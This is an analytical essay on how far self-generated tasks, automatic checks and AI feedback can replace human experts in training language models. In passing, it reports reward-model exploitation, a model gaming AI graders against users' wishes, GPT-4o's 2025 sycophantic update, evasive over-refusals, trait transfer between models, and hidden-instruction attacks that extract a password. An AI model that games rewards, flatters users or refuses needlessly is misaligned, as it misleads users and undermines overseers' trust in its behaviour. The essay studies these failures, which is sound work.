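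R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations and went straight to reinforcement learning. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%.

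During training, the model began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek gave it no examples of this at this stage. The pretraining text probably contained such examples. Guo and colleagues write that it included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. People also wrote many of the practice questions, including 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions. The team left out proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct.

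R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek used human annotators again. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then added more reinforcement learning, examples of ordinary writing and question answering, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table gives scores in percent.

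| Test | R1-Zero | After the human-edited examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The additions made R1 far better at following instructions and answering open-ended requests, but hardly changed its final score in mathematics. The human-edited examples initially lowered its mathematics score by 19 points, but later training restored it. For tasks that could not be scored reliably, Guo and colleagues still used human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because a model trained for longer may find ways to exploit the reward model.

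### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations but still needed questions. *LongZero* (2026) describes two ways researchers have since reduced the need for human material. Some replace the reference answers with a majority vote among the model's own answers, or with the model's confidence. Others have the model write the questions too.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with computer programs. One model both proposes and solves problems. To propose a problem, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the correct output. The system throws away programs that crash, use unsafe software packages or give different results when run twice.

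For example, the model might write a program that adds up the odd numbers in a list, with the input 3, 4, 5. Python returns 8. The system can turn this into three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it. The list 1, 7 would also be correct, because Python checks the answer by running it.
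- In induction, it sees a short description and several inputs with their outputs, and writes the program. Python tests this program on further inputs.

The solver scores 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.875. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but write that the model could have started without it.

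Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected questions, about 57,000 of them, scored 48.6. The first model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only programs.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Related models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The smallest seemed to level off on tasks like those it had practised, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from human-selected questions. Problems the model makes itself can replace commissioned ones here, but the model still relies on what it learned from human text and code.

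### Questions that stop making sense

Running Python code can't check the answers to most mathematics questions written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, with no outside check. The solver answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one, which is meant to favour questions neither too easy nor too hard. Huang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests after three rounds.

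Performance fell in longer runs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, found that R-Zero peaked in the second round. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), accuracy peaked in the fourth round and declined until the fifteenth.

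Many of R-Zero's questions had stopped making sense by the fifth round. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, examine 200 questions from each of the first five rounds, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The solver's answers disagree when a question lacks a necessary condition, just as they do when a question is hard. R-Zero's filter kept questions with a middling level of agreement, so it favoured faulty ones, and by the fifth round only 28% of the questions it kept were valid. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a sample. R-Zero penalises repetition but compares only the wording, so it missed questions that asked for the same calculation in different words.

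To measure the effect of the faulty questions, the researchers trained the solver on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets were the same except that GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 faulty questions in one of them. The solver's final score was 49.9 with the repaired set and 46.5 with the other.

The paper's own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise faulty questions. It also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and gives the questioner no reward if any of them is of the same type. A question has a 43% chance of passing (0.9^8) if a tenth of the batch is of its type, but only a 6% chance if three tenths are. R-Quest's highest score, 51.9, came in its tenth and last round.

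GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels from which the solver first learned to spot faulty questions, though R-Quest didn't use it after that. A company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to supply these labels. It could have its own model spend much longer checking each question, or use a small number of human examples to guide the questioner, as *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does. Those could be examples that already exist.

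Even when every answer can be checked perfectly, the problems an AI writes for itself may not be useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, a second copy of the model writes an easier, related one. A third copy, the guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity.

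Without the guide, more than 80% of the new theorems ended up with long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Lean could verify the proofs, but practising on these theorems helped the solver less with the original ones. When the researchers stopped training the copy that wrote theorems, the solver soon mastered every theorem that copy produced.

With all three parts working, the small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison favours the small model, which needed 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per theorem counting attempts on practice problems, while the large model had four per theorem. Bailey and colleagues' fitted curve levels off at about 67% of the theorems.

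The researchers also shaped the guide by rewriting its instructions to penalise flaws they had found in the generated theorems during a long test run. Although they didn't write any theorems for the solver, they wrote the rule that decided which ones were worth practising on. An automated company would need AI to do this as well.

Some systems bring in new material at every round. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to write and answer questions using a search engine, so the facts come from existing documents. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own visual problems was still improving in its fifth round. That run is too short to rule out a decline like R-Zero's, which began as late as the fifth round in one experiment.

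### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new. It may only make the model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. If so, the human text used in pretraining limits what a model can gain from training on tasks it makes itself.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

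pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a hard problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 60%, which is a large practical gain, but the base model could already produce the solution.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), that study found that training sometimes narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. This can happen if training concentrates on one kind of solution. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate rises from 5% to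 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only the first.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Bailey and colleagues' results support this. Their system proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, and it did better than repeated attempts by the original model. However, their starting model had already been trained extensively in Lean, so the experiment compares two amounts of reinforcement learning and does not show what the first round adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

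The two positions may differ less than they seem to. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* refers to "a few decisions the base model would not make". If a proof depends on five decisions, and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will find the whole proof about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each decision to 80%, the model will find the proof about a third of the time. Under the pass@k test, this counts as a new ability, although the base model could already make each decision some of the time. Practice on easier problems that need only one or two of the decisions could produce this improvement without any new human data.

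### Checks that are wrong

Automatic checks depend on good tests, and models already write some of these tests. To train R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their tests. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test inputs, and the team ran solutions submitted to the contests on them. The team discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept the tests that best caught known wrong solutions. Because this filtering relies on existing solutions, it works for contests with thousands of past entries but would be harder for a new kind of task.

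Tests that people have checked can also be faulty. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software developers reviewed. According to 硅星人, OpenAI examined 138 of them, found substantial faults in 59.4% and stopped using the benchmark. The rate for all 500 may be lower, because auditors have good reason to start with tasks that strong models keep failing. Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's study, the maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed.

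Because training gives the largest weights to rare results, a faulty test can push the model in the wrong direction as well as add noise. Suppose a test rejects 15 of 16 programs, including several correct ones, and accepts one that works only by accident. That program gets a weight of +3.9, and training makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

AI can help find such faults. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean. They used GPT-5 mini to look for translations that were impossible to prove, and removing these left 3,323. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes the written statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended. They used another model to judge that, and it may have made mistakes.

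Given the audits' findings, to replace human task writers a model needs only to make faulty tasks no more often than people do, or to be better at finding them afterwards.

### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

Most professional work can't be checked by running a test, so developers use rubrics. 硅星人 reports that the Chinese data company UniPat turned the judgement of medical, financial and legal experts into 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, or some 70,000 in all. A model could draft such a list in seconds, but it is difficult to notice what the list leaves out. A rubric for a hospital discharge letter might cover the diagnosis, the medicines and the next appointment but omit whether two of the medicines interact. A model trained on that rubric would get no reward for checking, and its scores would still look excellent.

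An expert can find such a gap by comparing the scores with her opinion of the letters. If she thinks a high-scoring letter is dangerous, the rubric needs another criterion. This takes much less of her time than writing every rubric, but still requires her judgement.

Chu and colleagues used no rubrics. Their model wrote its own open-ended tasks, and a reward model, retrained in every round, scored the answers. Over ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three tests of open-ended work rose from 9.6 to 20.8. When the researchers kept the reward model fixed, progress levelled off after about three rounds. They had started with an existing reward model trained on a combination of human and AI preference labels, so the system had some human judgement built in from the start.

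RL environments are harder to build than written tasks, because a simulated office has to react to whatever the model does. 硅星人 reports that many vendors still sell static material in which someone has marked out every step in advance. If a model takes a different route, this material can't simulate the result. AI is well suited to writing software that can, and an AI company employee at Toner and colleagues' workshop was already using it to generate environments.

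AI can't easily supply the content. One vendor buys the internal records of bankrupt companies that once had about 100 employees, then rebuilds their email, chat and ticketing systems for models to work in. The records contain realistic confusion that a model might not invent. They show what the employees did but seldom why, so the vendor has to find people who can explain. Buyers can vary the tasks to turn 100,000 items into perhaps 300,000, but the extra items cover the same kinds of work.

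Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments and has faced a shortage of expert attackers. Transformer reports that many other fields also have a shortage of experts. Recording experts at work is not an easy solution, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. McIntyre thinks the situation may change, but warns that a company that moves too fast will "just produce slop".

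McIntyre sells environments, so he benefits if customers believe they are hard to make. But the failure he describes matches what happened to R-Zero, which produced plenty of questions while their quality collapsed. Transformer also reports the sceptics' view that models can't simulate messy workplaces well enough, and won't be able to until they have data from real ones. Even so, a model can help with the parts it can simulate and leave experts to correct the rest. Whether the experts' share of the work then shrinks will depend on how well the model learns from their corrections.

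### Which work still needs experts

The need for experts varies with the kind of check that is available.

| Type of work | Can AI write the tasks? | What checks the result? | What are experts still needed for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Lean | Yes | A proof checker | Choosing which theorems matter |
| Mathematics in ordinary language | Yes, but faults build up over several rounds | A reference answer or a majority vote | Little, if a strong model can detect faulty questions |
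| Short, self-contained programs | Yes | Running the program | Very little |
| Changes to real software | Yes, from existing projects | Tests that miss some faults and reject some good work | Samples of maintainers' judgement |
| Law, finance and medicine | In part | Rubrics | Realistic cases and missing criteria |
| Defence against new kinds of attack | In part | Whether an attack succeeds | Designing the attacks |

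In the first three rows, a developer has little reason to commission more demonstrations or problems for training. People wrote the text the models learned from, and researchers still design the systems, but the amount of practice models can get no longer depends on experts' time. The other rows cover most of the economy and most of what data vendors sell.

Attacks on AI systems are a hard case because results can be checked automatically but good tasks are scarce. A program can check whether a hidden instruction made a model reveal a password, so a model that can find such attacks by trial and error could practise without human help, much as AlphaGo Zero did. McIntyre's company still needs human experts to create the tasks.

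### AI research as a test case

AI research includes work from several rows of the table, and some of its tasks can be checked very well. A company can ask a model to make a training program run faster, then confirm that the results are unchanged. It can also insert a bug into a working program and see whether the model restores the original loss. AI could generate enormous numbers of such tasks from a company's own code.

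Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2025 that these are not the tasks that hold research back. In his view, the important progress comes from examining data, building intuition and occasionally making a large bet. He gives an example from his work on Tülu 3, a set of models from Ai2, where a small synthetic dataset for following instructions unexpectedly improved the models' mathematics as well. A system that practised only on stated goals might not have found this improvement.

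A reader who expects rapid progress replied that forecasts of an intelligence explosion already assume AI that matches the best researchers at this messy work. The reply answers the charge that the forecasts ignore such work, but it doesn't explain how AI would learn to do it.

Self-made tasks might provide part of the training. A company could take the records of an old experiment, hide the result and ask the model to predict it. The result is already known, so the check is automatic and no expert needs to write anything. The Tülu 3 result would make a good question. A model that learned to predict surprising results would have something like research taste, though only for the kinds of experiment people had chosen to run.

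To go beyond those records, AI would have to run new experiments, and the time each one takes would matter a great deal. Bailey and colleagues' system needed 6.3 million attempts, each of which a computer could check automatically. Suppose a company needed as many attempts to teach research skills and could run 10,000 experiments at once. The training would take 26 days if each experiment lasted an hour, but 12 years if each lasted a week.

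AI can probably teach itself the parts of research that give quick results, including most of the programming and many small experiments. For slower decisions, such as which approach to pursue for six months, it would have to learn from far fewer attempts or rely on short experiments that predict the outcome of long ones. Until it can do one of these, an AI company's own researchers would be a more useful source of training data on these decisions than anyone a vendor could recruit.

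## Whether AI feedback can replace human preference labels

Developers have long paid people to judge which of two answers is better when no program can check them. A language model can make the same judgement for a few cents. In experiments on everyday tasks, models trained on AI judgements performed about as well as models trained on human ones. AI judges do much worse when they compare research proposals. People also still choose the standards the judges apply.

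### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels of harm. The team, at Anthropic, wrote 16 principles about harm, which it called a constitution. It started from a model that human preference labels had already made helpful but not careful. The first stage of training had four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
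2. The system draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer in that light.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It then repeats the criticism and rewriting with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
4. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt, and a judge model used one of the principles to choose between them. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge's probability for each answer became the label, so a 60% probability for one answer produced a weaker label than a probability near 100%. The team then trained a reward model on these labels and used reinforcement learning, just as it would have with human labels.

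AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and nearly as helpful. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because the human labels of harm dated from a time when workers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. Written principles do have the practical advantage that a company that changes its mind about evasive replies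 can rewrite a sentence and have the AI judge label everything again, while its old human labels would still reflect the old instructions.

Too much training on the AI labels made the model harsh with users or made it add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

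### A direct comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested what happens when only the source of the labels changes, which Constitutional AI did not do. They trained the smallest version of the language model PaLM 2 on either human labels or labels from the largest version, and people rated the results. The baseline in the table is the same small model before training on either kind of label.

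| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that raters preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies that raters preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies that raters called harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Accuracy of the reward model for summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

When raters directly compared summaries from the model trained on human labels with those from the model trained on AI labels, they preferred each half the time. Both kinds of training had made the summaries longer, which can sway raters. Correcting for length lowers the win rates against the baseline to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels.

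The reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting what people would choose, yet it trained an equally good summariser, possibly because random errors in labels do little damage. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score gap of 1. A judge that reversed 22% of these verdicts at random would choose A 63% of the time. The gap would shrink to about 0.5, but reinforcement learning would still favour A. Consistent errors are more serious because they can give the wrong answer the higher score, however many labels the developer collects.

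The largest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78% of pairs of summaries, slightly more often than human annotators agree with one another (73% to 77%). But Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, so its pairs were probably easier to judge than those used to measure agreement between humans.

Agreement with human preferences fell to 62.7% when the smallest PaLM 2 model was the judge, but summaries from a model trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. In another experiment, the learner and the judge started as the same model. The judge scored the learner's replies from 1 to 10, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. This result matters to a company that already has the strongest model, because it has no stronger model to use as a judge. The experiment doesn't establish how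 many times a model could improve itself this way.

For fields such as medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still recommend carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### What developers have disclosed since

Since those experiments, developers have expanded their use of AI judges from preference labels to testing models and, more recently, scoring answers against rubrics, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Olmo team trained Olmo 3 Think without human preference labels.

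The leading companies list the types of data they train on without giving proportions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data and human-generated text. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were trained on a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers. People still labelled preferences for the later Claude Fable 5.1, but it is unclear what share of the labels they supplied.

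### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A developer can use different labellers for different pairs. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset and then looked for the labels most likely to be wrong.

The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and used it to score both answers in every pair. If the answer GPT-4o had chosen scored much higher than the other, the label fitted the general pattern and they kept it. If it scored much lower, the label strongly contradicted the pattern and they reversed it without human review. Humans labeled the pairs just short of that extreme, where the scores contradicted the AI label less clearly. The researchers then trained the next reward model on the most reliable AI labels and the human labels, counting each human label several times, and repeated the process.

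On a collection of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, a reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, about the same as one trained entirely on human labels. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. On the conversations, a human label on a well-chosen pair improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as one on a randomly chosen pair. With no human labels, accuracy was still about 75% after five rounds.

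Assistants trained on the mixed labels also did slightly better than those trained only on human labels. They beat a baseline in 58.1% of conversations, compared with 55.7% for human labels alone and 49.2% for AI labels alone. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the final test relied on AI feedback too. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the experiment didn't test how well newly hired annotators would handle a stream of pairs chosen for their difficulty.

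At Lee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100,000 pairs by hand would cost $67,000. Having AI label them all and people relabel 6% would cost about $10,000, plus the computing for several reward models. The human relabelling would probably cost more in practice, since hard pairs take longer to judge.

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels, but they added AI labels to a dataset that people had already labelled completely, so the AI labels had little to contribute. Xu and colleagues' method saves human labelling by leaving most pairs to AI from the start.

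The 6% could fall, since a better judge would make fewer mistakes, and one trained on an earlier group's corrections might need fewer from the next. But Xu and colleagues designed their method for customers whose preferences differ from what a general model predicts, and some new human labels will be useful whenever the standard changes.

### Consistent errors in AI judges

A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The important questions are how closely these probabilities match and how the difference affects the trained model. The review also cites recent work on when a small amount of good human data is enough to correct a large number of biased AI labels.

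Lee and colleagues found that AI judges, especially small ones, favoured an answer because of its position, so they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. If a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%. If a judge gives 70% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50%, which favours neither answer.

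A judge's bias toward longer answers is harder to correct than its bias toward answers in a particular position, because reversing the order of the answers doesn't help. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, and a million more labels from that judge will only make that figure more precise. Reinforcement learning will then make the answers longer. If ordinary human raters also favor longer answers, comparing the judge with them won't reveal the bias.

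AI judges can also be overconfident. When Bai and colleagues asked a judge to reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on these labels gave extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the judge's choice but discarded most of its confidence.

A model trained against a biased judge may learn to produce whatever that judge rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. He reports that most user feedback on the model has been negative. This is a reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is the fault one would expect from too much training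 against AI graders.

### Traits that pass between models

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

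If a judge could pass on its traits in the same way, a company that used each model to train the next might spread a fault that no filter could find. Nief and colleagues' results make this less alarming. They trained student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a network without changing the original ones. In one set of runs with a Qwen model, the chance that an answer mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized added set. With a very large set it was 10.3%, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network.

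The effect also depended on Qwen's standard instructions, which introduce the model by name and which the student had seen throughout its training. When the researchers left them out of the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile and an unreliable way for traits to spread.

Some doubt remains because Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose training method is undisclosed. These experiments also used number sequences that the teacher model had written. A preference label carries much less information, often just a choice between two answers, so it may transmit hidden traits less well. Labels can still pass on ordinary biases. If a judge model favors long answers, its labels will train the next model to write them, and that model may become the next judge.

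### Judging research proposals

Summaries and polite replies are easier to judge than the decisions that automated research would require. In August, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Such research aims to understand and reduce the risks from AI, and much of it has no clear measure of success.

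Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To build the test, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. The team also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

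Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, while guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The models' errors make it unlikely that a low score reflects better judgement than the researchers', although nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points.

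These faults may be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, though most other models tested did not improve consistently.

Before discussion, researchers in the experiment agreed with one another on only 53% of preferences between proposals for the same question, barely better than chance. Getting good labels took selection as well as expert time. Four researchers worked on each of the 45 questions for about half an hour each, for a total of about 90 hours, or about an hour for each pair in the final test. Lee and colleagues, by comparison, estimated that an ordinary label costs 67 cents.

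A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* suggests that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. A better test for automated research would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced the more useful result, but someone would still have to decide what counts as useful.

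### What people still supply

People had a large part in all three experiments on replacing preference labels, as the next table shows.

| Study | AI judgements used in training | Human judgements used in training | Who judged the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness | 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | Crowdworkers, in 18,409 comparisons |
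| Lee and colleagues, AI version | All preference labels | None | People, in about 18,000 ratings across all versions |
| Xu and colleagues | Labels for 93–94% of pairs | Labels for 6–7% of pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

In the first two studies, human ratings justified the conclusion that AI labels work. A developer that repeats an established method doesn't need to prove this again each time, but it does need a way to detect when its AI judge has gone wrong. Occasional samples of human judgement can reveal this at a small fraction of the cost of having people label the training data.

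User reactions are another check and cost almost nothing to collect, but they can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

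Before the release, OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, which gave favourable results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the trial. Its written specification discouraged flattery, but none of its tests before release measured flattery specifically.

More human labels of the same kind would have made the model's flattery worse, because people sincerely liked being flattered in the moment. A different kind of human judgement helped, from testers and members of the public who looked at the model's behaviour as a whole. An AI judge with a clear rule against flattery might have caught the problem earlier than the thumbs-up ratings did. If AI ran the company, it would have to decide which of these conflicting signals to believe, which is a research decision even though the signals come from people.

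### A document in place of daily labels

A constitution or model specification, as companies call their written standards for a model's behaviour, also comes from people, but it delays research much less than collecting human comparisons does. Suppose an automated company trained a new model every week and needed as many human comparisons for each model as Bai and colleagues used. At three minutes per comparison, this would take about 6,800 hours of work a week, or 170 people working full time. The company could easily afford them, but its AI researchers would have to wait for their answers every week. A document can guide any number of judgements on any number of models, and people need to return to it only when they want to change it.

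The constitution can be so short because the judge has already learned a great deal about people from the human writing in its training data. A principle that refers to a wise and friendly person doesn't mention wifi, so the judge has to infer from that writing what such a person would say about it. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles did not significantly change how harmless the revised answers were. Most of the human contribution therefore comes from existing text, which requires no new work, and the constitution specifies which part of the judge's knowledge to apply.

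If commissioned data counts as research, a constitution could too, since it also exists to shape what a model learns. This seems right for some of the work of writing one. When Bai and colleagues noticed that their model was scolding people and reworded the principles, they were diagnosing and correcting a fault in training. An automated researcher could do the same by trying several wordings, training a small model on each and comparing the results with a sample of human judgements.

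Deciding what the document should require, however, is partly a question of who has the right to choose, as in the argument from authority. Examples include whether a model should refuse a certain request or tell a user something unwelcome. If people outside the laboratory settled such questions from time to time while AI drafted, tested and corrected the wording, the research could reasonably count as automated, since human researchers also take many of their goals from others. But if staff had to read the model's answers every week and adjust the principles until the judge's verdicts were acceptable, they would still be doing part of the research, even if the document was short.
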